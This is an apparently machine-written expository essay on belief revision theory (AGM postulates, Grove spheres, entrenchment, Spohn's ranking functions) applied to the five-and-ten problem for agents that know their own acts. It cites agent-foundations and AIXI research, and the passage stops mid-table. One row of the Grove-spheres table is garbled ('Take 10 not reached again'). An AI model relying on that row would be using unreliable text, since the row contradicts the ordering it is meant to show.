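# Ranking functions and belief revision for acts an agent is sure it will not take

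## The problem of comparing an act with one the agent is sure it will not take

Belief revision theory and ranking functions describe formally how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns that something it took to be false is true. Philosophers and computer scientists developed them to model ordinary learning, but they may also help with a problem in decision theory, the study of rational choice. An agent that already knows what it will do may still need to work out what would happen if it took another option, and the standard method for doing this fails when the agent is sure it will not take that option.

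Suppose an agent can pick up a $5 note or a $10 note, but not both, and cares only about money. It is sure that it will take the $5. It believes the $10 note is genuine but allows that it might be worthless paper. To work out whether taking the $5 is a mistake, the agent has to compare the $5 with what it would get by taking the $10 note, which it is sure it will not do.

### Expected utility and the zero denominator

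A probability function P gives every statement a number between 0 and 1. Logical truths get 1, and the probabilities of statements that exclude each other add up. The conditional probability of B given A is the share of A's probability that falls on cases where B holds as well:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Utility measures how good an outcome is for the agent, and here one dollar counts as one unit. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act. An agent that follows evidential decision theory chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

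Suppose the agent gives probability 0.9 to the $10 note's being genuine and probability 0 to its own taking it. The case "take 5 and genuine" then has probability 0.9, "take 5 and worthless" has 0.1, and both cases in which the agent takes the $10 have 0. Taking the $5 is worth 5 whatever the other note is. For the $10 the sum runs:

Expected utility of taking 10 = 10 × P(genuine | take 10) + 0 × P(worthless | take 10)

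P(genuine | take 10) = P(take 10 and genuine) / P(take 10) = 0/0

The ratio is undefined. A conditional probability q has to satisfy P(take 10 and genuine) = q × P(take 10), which here becomes 0 = q × 0 and is true of every q. Setting q to 0.9, the probability that the note is genuine, gives an expected utility of $9, but this assumes that taking the note has no bearing on whether it is genuine, and the agent's probabilities neither support that assumption nor count against it. The expected utility of taking the $10 could therefore be anything from $0 to $10. The agent ought to switch notes exactly when q is above one half, so its probabilities do not determine whether it should switch.

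### The five-and-ten problem

The example adapts the five-and-ten problem. In the version discussed in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), the value of each note is certain. The agent can take five dollars or ten, and only money matters, so the ten is obviously the right choice. Yet an agent that thinks of itself as part of its environment can come to know its own behaviour, and then one of the two suppositions it needs ("I take the five", "I take the ten") contradicts what it knows. Demski and Garrabrant do not expect intelligent machines to have this trouble in practice. The puzzle interests them because the confusion appears even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger amount of money. The example here adds the possibility that one note is worthless, which gives the rejected act two outcomes to weigh against each other.

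An agent can come to know its own act in several ways. The most familiar is by finishing deliberation, since someone who has settled on the $5 knows they will take it before reaching for it. A program may also know its own code. Logic determines what a deterministic program does with a given input, and a probability function gives every logical truth probability 1, so an ideal reasoner that knows its code and its input is already certain of its act. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) make the same point about a deterministic world in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, where they note that an accurate enough description of such a world gives probability zero to every act the agent will not perform. Real reasoners do not see all the consequences of what they know, but they can still work out what they are going to do, so the problem remains without the idealisation.

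Self-knowledge can also come from experience. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study learning agents that predict both their own acts and what they will observe. They prove that if an agent's hypotheses include the truth about itself and its surroundings, its predictions of its own acts converge on its actual behavior. If such an agent always takes the $5, it will become increasingly sure that it will do so again.

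### Expectations that nothing corrects

Suppose the agent does assign a value to taking the $10 note, but sets it too low because it expects the note to turn out worthless. It takes the $5 instead. Since it never tries to spend the $10 note, it sees nothing that contradicts its expectation, and it makes the same choice next time. This expectation is a spurious counterfactual, an unwarranted expectation that a rejected act would turn out badly, which keeps the agent rejecting it. The Alignment Forum's entry *Spurious Counterfactuals* reserves the term for a narrower case, in which the agent can prove a statement that gives the act a low value only because the proof leads it to act in a way that makes the statement true. Such proofs usually use Löb's theorem, a result about provability in logic.

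Other bad expectations come from what the agent knows about its own character. In an informal version of the puzzle, from the LessWrong entry *5 and 10*, the agent reasons that it always goes for the most money, so if it took the $5, the $5 would have to be more than the $10. It lets this premise about its habits override the fact that $10 is more than $5, and concludes that it should take the $5.

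People also have odd thoughts of this sort, mostly without harm. As Demski and Garrabrant observe, someone who knows they will take the $10 might say they would have to be blind to take the $5. The prediction is absurd, but it counts against the worse option, so the person still takes the $10. An equally absurd prediction about taking the $10 could lead an agent to choose the $5 instead.

Such an expectation can last indefinitely, and this has been proved for at least one idealised agent. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect reinforcement learner, picks its acts by expected future reward, averaged over all computable environments with some weight on each. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) deliberately choose bad weights. They take any computable rule of behaviour and construct an environment that looks ordinary as long as the agent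 follows the rule, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. They then put most of the weight on this environment. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the punishing environment has about 91 per cent of the weight, departing can be worth at most about 0.09, so the agent departs only if the reward it expects from following the rule is 0.1 or less. While it follows the rule, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture of environments assign the same probabilities to everything it could observe, so no observation shifts weight from one to the other.

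Leike and Hutter call this weighting the dogmatic prior. It doesn't involve division by zero, because AIXI treats its acts as inputs to the world and assigns them no probabilities. An agent can have a definite expectation about the result of every act and still be stuck following one policy.

The lack of feedback also occurs without this artificial prior. In general, AIXI learns to predict the value of the acts it takes but does not necessarily learn the value of those it doesn't take. Meulemans and colleagues point out that agents in repeated games have the same problem. Such an agent plans using beliefs about what would follow moves that are never made, and these beliefs can be wrong without any observation ever refuting them.

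### Defined, graded and reasonable

An expectation about a rejected act is useful in a decision only if it is defined, graded and reasonable. The first condition rules out 0/0, which is undefined. The expectation must be graded because an agent with a sure $5 at stake needs to know how firmly to rely on the verdict that the $10 note would be genuine. To be reasonable, it must be based on what the agent has grounds to believe about the note, and must not become more pessimistic merely because the agent is going to leave the note where it is.

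Reasonableness is the hardest of these to make exact. The right answer looks easy to write down from outside the problem because an outside observer has already separated the agent from the rest of the world and can ask what happens when a different agent takes its place. The agent does not have this outside view. Demski and Garrabrant leave open whether any "correct" counterfactuals exist, but they insist that intelligent agents do something when they make decisions and that nobody yet understands what it is. In the case of the two notes, at least, it is clear enough what a bad answer would be.

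### What a little uncertainty achieves

The obvious repair is to keep the probability of every act above zero, since no agent is perfectly predictable. Even an agent that knows its program cannot be sure that its hardware will work correctly. With this repair, the ratio is defined and comes in degrees, but it may not be reasonable, as a comparison of two agents shows.

| Case | Probability for agent A | Probability for agent B |
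|---|---|---|
| Take 5 and genuine | 0.891 | 0.899 |
| Take 5 and worthless | 0.099 | 0.091 |
| Take 10 and genuine | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Take 10 and worthless | 0.001 | 0.009 |

Both agents are 99 per cent sure of taking the $5, and both give the $10 note a 90 per cent chance of being genuine. Agent A expects $9 from taking the note, but agent B expects only $1 and so does not take it. Making the agents surer that they will take the $5 would not help B, since dividing the small probabilities of taking a genuine note and of taking a fake one by a thousand does not change their ratio.

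B's probabilities need not contain any error. It may think that it would reach for the $10 only if something had gone wrong with it (the stock example is a cosmic ray striking its circuits), and that it would then be likely to pick up a dud. Soares and Fallenstein attribute the problem to conditioning on the act, which brings in whatever would have caused the agent to perform it, and those causes may have nothing to do with what the act is worth. Making the agent uncertain about its situation does not help, because an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can have the same trouble when it considers the case where it does face it.

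Meulemans and colleagues adopt the repair openly. Their agent's hypotheses cover its own behaviour as well as its surroundings, and they require every possible history to have positive probability, a condition they call a grain of uncertainty. This is easy to satisfy, since one hypothesis on which everything happens at random is enough. In the example of the two notes, suppose the agent puts 0.999 on the hypothesis that it always takes the $5 and that the other note is genuine with probability 0.9. It puts the remaining 0.001 on the hypothesis that its act and the state of the note are each decided by the toss of a fair coin. The probability of taking the $10 is now 0.0005, and in half of those cases the note is genuine, so the expected utility of taking it is exactly $5, the same as for taking the $5 note. The well-founded hypothesis rules out taking the $10, so it has no effect on this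 calculation, and the result depends entirely on the coin-toss hypothesis. More varied hypotheses would often give a better estimate, but requiring positive probability does not ensure one.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that a variant of AIXI can fail to learn a very simple environment even with unlimited data. The agent predicts its acts and observations as a single sequence, and it gives every history positive probability. The environment returns each act as the next observation, yet for some sequences of acts the agent's predictions do not converge on the right answer. An adversary has to choose those acts, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever choose them itself. They also show that rescaling the probabilities, which can add up to less than one in their model, lets the agent learn any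 deterministic environment.

### Possible worlds and plain belief

Another approach starts from belief and sets probability aside for now. Formal epistemologists call the four cases in the table possible worlds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, a possible world is a complete specification of only the features that matter in the context. The notes' serial numbers do not matter here, so four worlds are enough. A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. "The agent takes the $10" is the set of two worlds in which it does so, "the $10 note is genuine" is another pair, and their conjunction is the set containing the one world they share. One proposition entails another when every world in the first is also in the second.

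Belief in the plain sense has no degrees. An agent believes a proposition, disbelieves it (believes its negation), or suspends judgement. The agent in the example believes the actual world is the one in which it takes the $5 and the $10 note is genuine. It believes every proposition that is true in that world and disbelieves the rest.

Belief differs from high probability. *Ranking Theory*, by Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, requires an agent's beliefs to be consistent and to include everything that follows from them. Beliefs defined by high probability can violate this requirement. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99 per cent chance of losing. If 95 per cent is enough for belief, the agent believes of each ticket that it will lose and also believes that one will win, and those beliefs cannot all be true. Some philosophers conclude that rational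 beliefs need not include everything that follows from them. *Ranking Theory* keeps the requirement and gives belief its own theory, which represents degrees of belief with ranks, or whole-number grades of disbelief.

Reading belief as probability 1 preserves the logic of belief, but conditioning on the rejected act again requires dividing by zero. It also makes belief too rigid, because updating by conditional probability never raises a probability of zero. The agent in the example would accept that it had taken the $10 if it found the note in its hand. "Sure" here therefore means that the agent disbelieves it will take the $10 but could revise that disbelief. The two worlds in which it takes the $10 remain possible, even though it thinks neither is actual.

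The agent's current beliefs do not settle which of those two worlds it should turn to. Its beliefs about what is true if it takes the $10 do not help if "if" is read as material implication, which is true whenever the first part is false. Because the agent is sure it will not take the $10, it believes both "if I take the $10, the note is genuine" and "if I take the $10, the note is worthless". Kern-Isberner and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that an unknown animal called Tweetie is not a penguin, and who therefore believes, in this sense, that if Tweetie is a penguin it can fly. On learning that Tweetie is a penguin, the same person would conclude that it cannot fly. Two agents can agree in everything they now believe about the notes, and yet one of them, on finding the $10 in its hand, would go on trusting it while the other would decide it was worthless. They differ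 in how they are disposed to revise their beliefs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such dispositions as part of a belief state.

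## Revising a set of beliefs by a disbelieved act

Belief revision theory deals with new information that contradicts something the agent believes, which is the case where conditional probability fails. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson gave the theory its standard form in *On the logic of theory change* (1985), and it is now called AGM after their initials.

AGM describes an agent by its belief set, K, which contains every sentence the agent takes to be true and every logical consequence of those sentences. Nobody draws all the consequences of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi read a belief set as what an agent is committed to believing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* explains. For example, the agent with the two notes is committed to believing that it will take the less valuable note, whether or not it has drawn that conclusion.

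A simple way to add a sentence A to a set of beliefs K is expansion, written K + A, which adds A and draws the consequences. Expansion fails when A describes an act the agent believes it will not take. If K contains "I do not take the $10", adding "I take the $10" produces a contradiction, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. The agent would then believe both that the note is genuine and that it is worthless, so the expanded set is useless. Revision, written K ∗ A, adds A and also removes enough of the old beliefs to keep the result consistent.

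### The eight postulates

AGM sets conditions, called postulates, that any rational way of revising beliefs must meet, but it does not pick out one correct way of removing them. *Belief Revision I* (Huber 2013) lists eight postulates, though their names vary between authors. In the table, Cn(X) stands for all the logical consequences of X, ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∈ for "belongs to" and ⊆ for "is contained in".

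| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ A = Cn(K ∗ A) | The new belief set contains all its consequences. |
| Success | A ∈ K ∗ A | The agent believes A after revising by it. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ A ⊆ K + A | The agent comes to believe nothing beyond what follows from its old beliefs together with A. |
| Preservation | If ¬A ∉ K, then K ⊆ K ∗ A | If the agent did not disbelieve A, it keeps all its old beliefs. |
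| Extensionality | If A and B are logically equivalent, then K ∗ A = K ∗ B | The wording of the new information makes no difference. |
| Consistency | If A is consistent, then K ∗ A is consistent | Only a contradictory input can produce contradictory beliefs. |
| Superexpansion | K ∗ (A ∧ B) ⊆ (K ∗ A) + B | Revising by A and B together yields nothing beyond what revising by A and then adding B would yield. |
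| Subexpansion | If ¬B ∉ K ∗ A, then (K ∗ A) + B ⊆ K ∗ (A ∧ B) | If the agent would not disbelieve B after revising by A, then revising by both yields everything that revising by A and then adding B would yield. |

Suppose the agent revises by "I take the $10". Success requires the new belief set to contain this sentence, and Closure requires it to contain the sentence's consequences, such as "I do not take the $5". Since taking the $10 is logically possible, Consistency requires the new set to be free of contradictions. The agent therefore has a definite and consistent set of beliefs about the case in which it takes the $10, even though it was sure it would not take it. The same holds for any logically possible act. If the act is a contradiction, the agent believes everything, by Success and Closure.

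Success is the most controversial of the basic postulates, because an agent might find some claims so implausible that nothing could make it believe them. This matters less when the agent is only making a supposition. An agent that wants to know what to expect if it takes the $10 doesn't have to trust a report that it did. Success only requires it to keep that supposition while it works out the answer.

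### Moving to the nearest worlds

Grove (1988), in *Two modellings for theory change*, modelled revision using possible worlds arranged in nested spheres. The innermost sphere contains the worlds in which everything the agent believes is true, and each larger sphere adds worlds that are further from the agent's beliefs. To revise by A, the agent finds the smallest sphere that contains any A-worlds, meaning worlds where A is true. It then believes whatever holds in all the A-worlds of that sphere. If A is compatible with its old beliefs, that sphere is the innermost one.

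Grove proved that every such system of spheres produces a revision that satisfies all eight postulates, and that every revision satisfying them comes from some system of spheres. We can therefore check what the postulates allow by looking at the possible systems of spheres. In the example, the innermost sphere contains only the world "take 5 and genuine". The other three worlds can come in any order, and two of the possibilities follow.

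| Distance from the agent's beliefs | Sound order | Spurious order |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest | Take 5 and genuine | Take 5 and genuine |
| Second | Take 10 and genuine | Take 5 and worthless |
| Third | Take 10 not reached again; take 5 and worthless | Take 10 and worthless |
| Furthest | Take 10 and worthless | Take 10 and genuine |

In its third row, the sound order adds just one world, "take 5 and worthless".

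In the sound order, the closest worlds where the agent takes the $10 are in the second sphere, and the note is genuine there. In the spurious order, the closest such worlds are in the third sphere, where the note is worthless. Agents with these two orders have the same beliefs before revising, and by Grove's theorem both satisfy all eight postulates.

### Why the postulates do not protect the note

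Preservation applies only when the agent does not disbelieve the new sentence. Here the agent disbelieves A, so Preservation does not require it to keep any of its beliefs, including the belief that the note is genuine. Inclusion limits the new beliefs to K + A, but in this case K + A contains every sentence, so Inclusion does not exclude any belief.

The last two postulates relate revisions by different sentences. Given the other six, they are equivalent to Hans Rott's condition that revising by "A or B" gives the same result as revising by A, the same result as revising by B, or what those two results have in common. "I take the $10" is equivalent to "I take the $10 and it is genuine, or I take the $10 and it is worthless". After revising by it, the agent may therefore believe that the note is genuine, believe that it is worthless, or suspend judgement. These are the only possible answers,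 so the postulates exclude none of them.

Revising by a disbelieved act can make an agent lose beliefs that have nothing to do with the act. *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages* (Parikh 1999) describes a rule on which, whenever new information contradicts any of an agent's beliefs, the agent discards all of them and keeps only the consequences of the new information. The rule satisfies the six basic postulates, and it also satisfies the other two, since it corresponds to a system with only two spheres, one for the agent's beliefs and one for all worlds. If an agent that was sure it would not take the $10 used this rule to suppose that it did, it would also lose its belief about what day it was.

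Parikh proposes a further axiom to prevent this. If an agent's beliefs divide into two groups that share no vocabulary, information about the subject of one group should not change the beliefs in the other. An agent who learns he was wrong about where his children are, for example, should not change his beliefs about an election in India. "I take the $5" and "the $10 note is genuine" have separate vocabularies, so the axiom requires the agent to keep believing that the note is genuine, which is the reasonable result.

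However, the result depends on which sentences count as basic. In Parikh's example, two children, Vikram and Uma, have gone to a film together, and he believes they are still out. If he takes "they are both home or both out" as a basic sentence, then when he finds Uma at home, he keeps that sentence and concludes that Vikram is home too. The agent could likewise describe its situation with the basic sentences "I take the $10" and "I take the less valuable note". Together, these can express everything about the four worlds. The agent believes the second, so the axiom now requires it to keep that belief. If it supposes that it takes the $10, it concludes that the $10 note must be worthless.

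Neither vocabulary is logically preferable to the other. A good reason to treat "genuine" as basic is that picking up a banknote does not affect whether it is a forgery, but this is a belief about how the world works, which the agent must have before revising.

### What to give up first

Entrenchment describes the same choice in terms of sentences. One belief is more entrenched than another if the agent would be less willing to give it up. To revise by A, the agent keeps the sentences more entrenched than ¬A, adds A and draws the consequences. The order must meet a few conditions to be coherent. For example, a sentence is never more entrenched than anything it implies, and a conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part. Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that entrenchment orders meeting these conditions produce exactly the revisions that satisfy the eight postulates.

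Three of the agent's beliefs matter here:

- about its act: "I take the $5";
- about the note: "the $10 note is genuine";
- about its own rationality: "I take the less valuable note".

The agent believes that it will not take the $10, that the $10 note is genuine, and that it chooses badly. Any two of these beliefs imply the third. When the agent supposes that it takes the $10, it must give up the first belief and at least one of the other two, because those two together imply the first. If it gives up the belief that it chooses badly, it can still believe that the note is genuine. If it still believes that it chooses badly, it will conclude that the note is worthless and that taking it was the bad choice.

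The agent now believes both material conditionals from the earlier discussion, "if I take the $10, the note is genuine" and "if I take the $10, the note is worthless". Entrenchment also determines which of them, if either, survives the revision. After the revision, the agent will believe that the note is genuine exactly when the first conditional is more entrenched than "I take the $5". The two conditionals together are equivalent to "I take the $5", so they cannot both be more entrenched than it is. At most one of them survives, and only if the agent has some reason to believe it besides its certainty about its act.

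Gärdenfors suggested that agents should first give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power, which usually means keeping laws of nature over single facts. This is sensible in science, but it could mislead an agent thinking about itself. "I always choose badly" looks like a law, and an agent that treats it as one will give up a single fact, such as "This note is genuine", to keep it.

### Conditionals as beliefs

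Revision offers a better reading of "if" than the material conditional does. Under the Ramsey test, which comes from a footnote by Frank Ramsey, an agent should accept "if A, then B" exactly when it would believe B after revising by A. An agent with the sound order accepts "if I take the $10, it is genuine" and rejects "if I take the $10, it is worthless". No agent can accept both, because its revised beliefs must be consistent.

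Gärdenfors proved in 1986 that, except in trivial cases, revision cannot satisfy Success, Consistency and Preservation if these conditionals are stored in the belief set. Storing them there would let the agent reason from them as it does from its other beliefs. Lindström's *The Ramsey Test and the Indexicality of Conditionals* gives a version of the proof that fits the example of the notes.

Let G be a belief set that contains "I take the $5" and leaves open whether the note is genuine. Let H be a belief set that contains "the note is genuine" and leaves open which act I take. Let K contain everything in G and everything in H, including their conditionals. Let A be the sentence "either I take the $10 or the note is worthless".

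1. A is compatible with G, so by Preservation G ∗ A still contains "I take the $5". By the Ramsey test, G contains "if A, then I take the $5".
2. A is also compatible with H, so H ∗ A still contains "the note is genuine", and H contains "if A, then the note is genuine".
3. K contains both conditionals. By the Ramsey test, K ∗ A contains both "I take the $5" and "the note is genuine".
4. By Success, K ∗ A also contains A, which contradicts those two sentences taken together. But A is consistent, so by Consistency K ∗ A has to be consistent as well.

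The problem comes from letting K inherit the conditionals in G and H. Lindström uses another example to show why K should not inherit them. Someone accepts that if there is a storm tomorrow, the old oak will still be standing. They then learn that the tree has termites. They keep all their factual beliefs, since the discovery contradicts none of them, but they may well stop accepting the conditional.

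An agent should keep an order of worlds or an entrenchment order, and use it to work out what to expect from taking the $10 note each time it needs to know. It should not store its expectations about rejected acts as facts and assume that they will last until something contradicts them.

This is close to Levi's reply to Gärdenfors. Levi accepts the Ramsey test but denies that conditionals are true or false, so he excludes them from belief sets. Leitgeb (2010), in *On the Ramsey Test without Triviality*, develops a related view, on which conditionals describe nothing and only have a role in inference. Lindström lets conditionals be true or false, but holds that what they express depends on the belief state of the person considering them. The same conditional sentence can then express different propositions in G and K, which blocks the third step of the proof. Lindström constructs a model in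 which the Ramsey test and Preservation both hold on this reading.

Gärdenfors saw a choice between giving up the Ramsey test and giving up Preservation. *Belief revision, epistemic conditionals and the Ramsey test* (Lindström and Rabinowicz 1992) explores what happens when either one is weakened. Lin's *Belief Revision Theory* gives a reason to doubt Preservation that does not depend on the Ramsey test. Suppose someone believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. On learning that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, she stops believing that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet is French, but still believes that Satie is French. She then learns that Verdi and Satie are compatriots. This is compatible with her current beliefs, so Preservation requires her to keep believing that Satie is French. Yet it seems reasonable for her to wonder whether all three are Italian. Lin leaves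 open whether a defender of Preservation can explain the case away.

Levi's reply is enough for choosing between two notes. The agent needs to know what it would believe about the $10 note if it took that note, and it can work this out from its order of worlds without also believing a conditional. But it loses a simple treatment of conditionals inside conditionals, such as "if I take the $10, then if the shop refuses it, I will go to the bank". Under the Ramsey test, these require one revision after another.

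### Degrees and repeated revision

An order of worlds does not show how much more plausible one world is than another. Two agents with the sound order both put "take 10 and genuine" before "take 10 and worthless", so both expect the $10 note to be genuine if they take it. One might abandon that expectation at the first odd look from a shopkeeper, while the other would insist on hearing from the central bank. AGM represents both agents in the same way because it uses only the order.

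AGM also gives no rule for the next revision. The agent starts with a belief set and an entrenchment order, but the postulates constrain only the new belief set and don't supply a new order. In Huber's example, Sophia believes that it will rain on Tuesday and be sunny on Wednesday, and that forecasts are always reliable. She hears a forecast of rain for both days and gives up her belief about Wednesday. Then Tuesday turns out sunny. She has to decide whether she misheard the forecast or trusted forecasts too much, and her old order doesn't settle this because she formed it before she heard the forecast.

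Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four more postulates for repeated revision in 1997. In terms of worlds, revising by A must preserve the order among the worlds where A is true and the order among the worlds where A is false. A world where A is true that was nearer than one where A is false must stay nearer, and one that was at least as near must stay at least as near.

These rules still leave a lot open. Suppose the agent with the sound order revises by "I take the $10", and then learns that the $10 note is worthless. It must choose between "take 5 and worthless" and "take 10 and worthless". The first was nearer before the revision, and the new postulates allow it to stay nearer or become farther than the second. Craig Boutilier's natural revision moves to the front only the nearest world in which the agent takes the $10, so the agent concludes that it must have taken the $5 after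 all. Under Abhaya Nayak's lexicographic revision, every world in which it takes the $10 moves ahead of every world in which it does not, so the agent concludes that it is holding a worthless $10 note.

Nayak's answer is clearly better for thinking through the results of an act, since the agent should not drop the supposition halfway through. The agent could also avoid the problem by revising once, by "I take the $10 and it is worthless". But revising once does not help an agent that has really changed its mind and will need a new order for another decision tomorrow.

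Darwiche and Pearl's approach is still dominant, but Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, prove that its postulates conflict with Parikh's axiom, so an agent cannot simply combine the rule that protected the note with the standard rules for repeated revision. They conclude that classical AGM still has no fully satisfactory solution. In other methods, the new information comes with an indication of how firmly to accept it, for instance at least as firmly as some other belief. Huber observes that it is a small step from there to giving that firmness as a number.

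## Grading disbelief with ranking functions

In *Ranking Functions, AGM Style*, Wolfgang Spohn dates his ranking functions to a 1983 thesis and traces them to Gärdenfors's first papers on belief revision. He wanted a theory of how an agent should change its beliefs any number of times, and he found that an order of worlds was not enough.

In *Ordinal Conditional Functions* (1988), Spohn asks how an agent should reorder worlds by plausibility after it learns A. He rejects two methods, now called lexicographic and natural revision. In his view, lexicographic revision gives the new information too much weight, because it ranks even the most far-fetched A-world above every world where A is false, and natural revision gives it too little, because the agent gives up A as soon as anything it had inferred from A turns out to be false.

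He also objected that an agent cannot in general undo either change. Suppose the agent with the sound order becomes convinced that it will take the $10, and then returns to its former view. Its original order was "take 5 and genuine", "take 10 and genuine", "take 5 and worthless", "take 10 and worthless". If it moves all the worlds where it takes the $10 to the front, and then all the worlds where it takes the $5, the two middle worlds swap places. The agent is again sure that it will take the $5, but its order has changed, because an order does not show how far apart the worlds were.

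Spohn therefore let the order have gaps, so that distances count, and attached a degree of firmness to each new piece of information.

### The axioms

A ranking function κ gives every proposition a rank, which is a whole number from 0 upwards or infinity. The rank measures how strongly the agent disbelieves the proposition. There are three axioms:

κ(all worlds) = 0

κ(no worlds) = ∞

κ(A or B) = the smaller of κ(A) and κ(B)

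By the third axiom, a proposition containing finitely many worlds has the rank of its least disbelieved world, so four numbers are enough to describe the agent with the two notes. Adding a world to a proposition lowers its rank only if the agent disbelieves that world less than all the others in it. In probability theory, the probabilities of worlds add, so each further world can make a proposition more probable.

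The agent disbelieves A when κ(A) is positive and believes A when κ(not A) is positive. Rank 0 means only that the agent does not disbelieve A. If A and its negation both have rank 0, the agent suspends judgement. They cannot both have positive ranks, because "A or not A" covers all worlds and so has rank 0.

These definitions make the agent's beliefs consistent and closed under logical consequence. In the lottery with 100 tickets, an agent that believes one of them will win gives rank 0 to "some ticket wins", so "this ticket wins" must also have rank 0 for at least one ticket. If the agent treats all the tickets alike, it gives rank 0 to each one's winning and suspends judgement about whether that ticket will win.

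A two-sided rank puts belief and disbelief on one scale:

τ(A) = κ(not A) − κ(A)

It is positive when the agent believes A, negative when it disbelieves A, and 0 when it suspends judgement. The table shows numerical ranks for the four worlds under the sound and spurious orders, along with the resulting ranks of the propositions that matter.

| | Sound ranking | Spurious ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Take 5 and genuine | 0 | 0 |
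| Take 5 and worthless | 3 | 1 |
| Take 10 and genuine | 2 | 6 |
| Take 10 and worthless | 5 | 2 |
| κ(take 5) | 0 | 0 |
| κ(take 10) | 2 | 2 |
| κ(genuine) | 0 | 0 |
| κ(worthless) | 3 | 1 |

In both columns, only "take 5 and genuine" has rank 0, so the two agents believe the same propositions. Both are sure to degree 2 that they will take the $5, but one believes to degree 3 that the $10 note is genuine, and the other believes it to degree 1.

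### Ranks given an act

The conditional rank of B given A is the degree to which the agent disbelieves B on the supposition that A is true:

κ(B | A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A), if κ(A) is finite

Equivalently, the agent's disbelief in "A and B" is its disbelief in A plus its disbelief in B given A. Here are both agents' ranks, supposing they take the $10.

| Given "take 10" | Sound ranking | Spurious ranking |
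|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 2 − 2 = 0 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Worthless | 5 − 2 = 3 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The agent with the sound ranking disbelieves to degree 3 that the note would be worthless. The agent with the spurious ranking disbelieves to degree 4 that it would be genuine. Both are sure they will not take the note, but each has a definite expectation about what would happen if they did. Calculating a conditional probability here would require dividing by zero, whereas conditional ranks are calculated by subtraction, which works for any finite ranks. Spohn explains the similarity between the two calculations by interpreting ranks as orders of magnitude of infinitely small probabilities, so that dividing probabilities corresponds to subtracting ranks.

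The expectation also comes in degrees. Huber, in a chapter also called *Ranking Theory*, interprets a degree of disbelief as the number of independent, barely reliable reports needed to make the agent give it up. If an agent supposes it has taken the $10 note and disbelieves to degree 3 that the note is worthless, it would stop disbelieving this after three independent, barely reliable shopkeepers had refused the note.

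### Why the axioms allow the spurious ranking

In *A Survey of Ranking Theory* (2009), Spohn shows how little the axioms assume. He derives the third axiom from the definition of conditional ranks above and the requirement that an agent never disbelieve every way in which its supposition could be true. On the supposition "A or B", the agent then cannot disbelieve both A and B, so either κ(A) − κ(A or B) or κ(B) − κ(A or B) must be 0. Since neither difference can be negative, κ(A or B) is the smaller of κ(A) and κ(B), which is the third axiom. As Huber puts it, the axioms require only that an agent's beliefs be consistent and that its conditional beliefs be consistent too.

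The spurious ranking passes this test because an agent with that ranking expects that if it takes the $10 note, the note will be worthless, and does not also expect the note to be genuine. The axioms thus ensure that the expectation is defined and graded, but not that it is reasonable.

Ranks make it easier to say where the spurious ranking goes wrong. Spohn calls A a reason for B when the agent believes B more firmly given A than given not-A. With the sound ranking, the agent disbelieves "worthless" to degree 3 whichever note it takes, so its choice is no reason to think the $10 note is good or bad. With the spurious ranking, it disbelieves "worthless" to degree 1 given that it takes the $5, and believes it to degree 4 given that it takes the $10. It therefore treats taking the $10 note as a reason to think the note is worthless. An agent could have grounds for this, for instance if a swindler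 leaves bad notes wherever he expects people to reach, but the agent in the example has none.

Under the axioms, "take 10 and worthless" is at least as strongly disbelieved as "worthless", so κ(worthless | take 10) is at least κ(worthless) − κ(take 10). An agent that disbelieves "worthless" more strongly than "take 10" must therefore expect the note to be genuine if it takes it. This guarantee applies to the agent with the sound ranking, whose degrees are 3 and 2, but not to the other agent, whose degrees are 1 and 2. The guarantee is weak, since an agent may well be surer of what it is about to do than of a stranger's banknote.

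### Learning something to a chosen firmness

Spohn's rule for changing ranks, which he calls conditionalization, applies when an agent learns A to firmness n:

- Where A is true, a world's new rank is its old rank minus κ(A).
- Where A is false, a world's new rank is its old rank minus κ(not A), plus n.

The rule applies only when κ(A) and κ(not A) are both finite. It sets κ(A) to 0 and κ(not A) to n, so the agent believes A to degree n. The ranks of all the A-worlds shift by the same amount, as do the ranks of all the not-A-worlds, so differences in rank within each group stay the same. Spohn's justification is that information about A alone gives the agent no reason to change its mind about what is likely if A is true or if A is false.

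The firmness n depends on the source of the information. One of Spohn's examples is the claim that there are tigers in the Amazon jungle. A person would accept it more firmly after reading it in an article by a famous zoologist in *Nature* than in a sensationalist newspaper, and more firmly still after travelling there and seeing the tigers.

With this rule the agent can return to its old state. Suppose the agent with the sound ranking learns "take 10" to firmness 4. The two worlds where it takes the $10 drop to 0 (genuine) and 3 (worthless), and the two where it takes the $5 rise to 4 and 7. If it then learns "take 5" to firmness 2, the $5 worlds return to 0 and 3, and the $10 worlds return to 2 and 5.

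### Growing surer of one's own act

In Prakash Shenoy's variant of Spohn's rule, n measures the strength of the evidence and is added to the agent's existing firmness of belief. If each occasion on which the agent takes the $5 is evidence of strength 1, eight of them raise the firmness of its belief in "take 5" from 2 to 10. Spohn's rule gives the same result in one step if the agent learns "take 5" to firmness 10.

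| World | Sound, before | Sound, after | Spurious, before | Spurious, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 5 and genuine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take 5 and worthless | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Take 10 and genuine | 2 | 10 | 6 | 14 |
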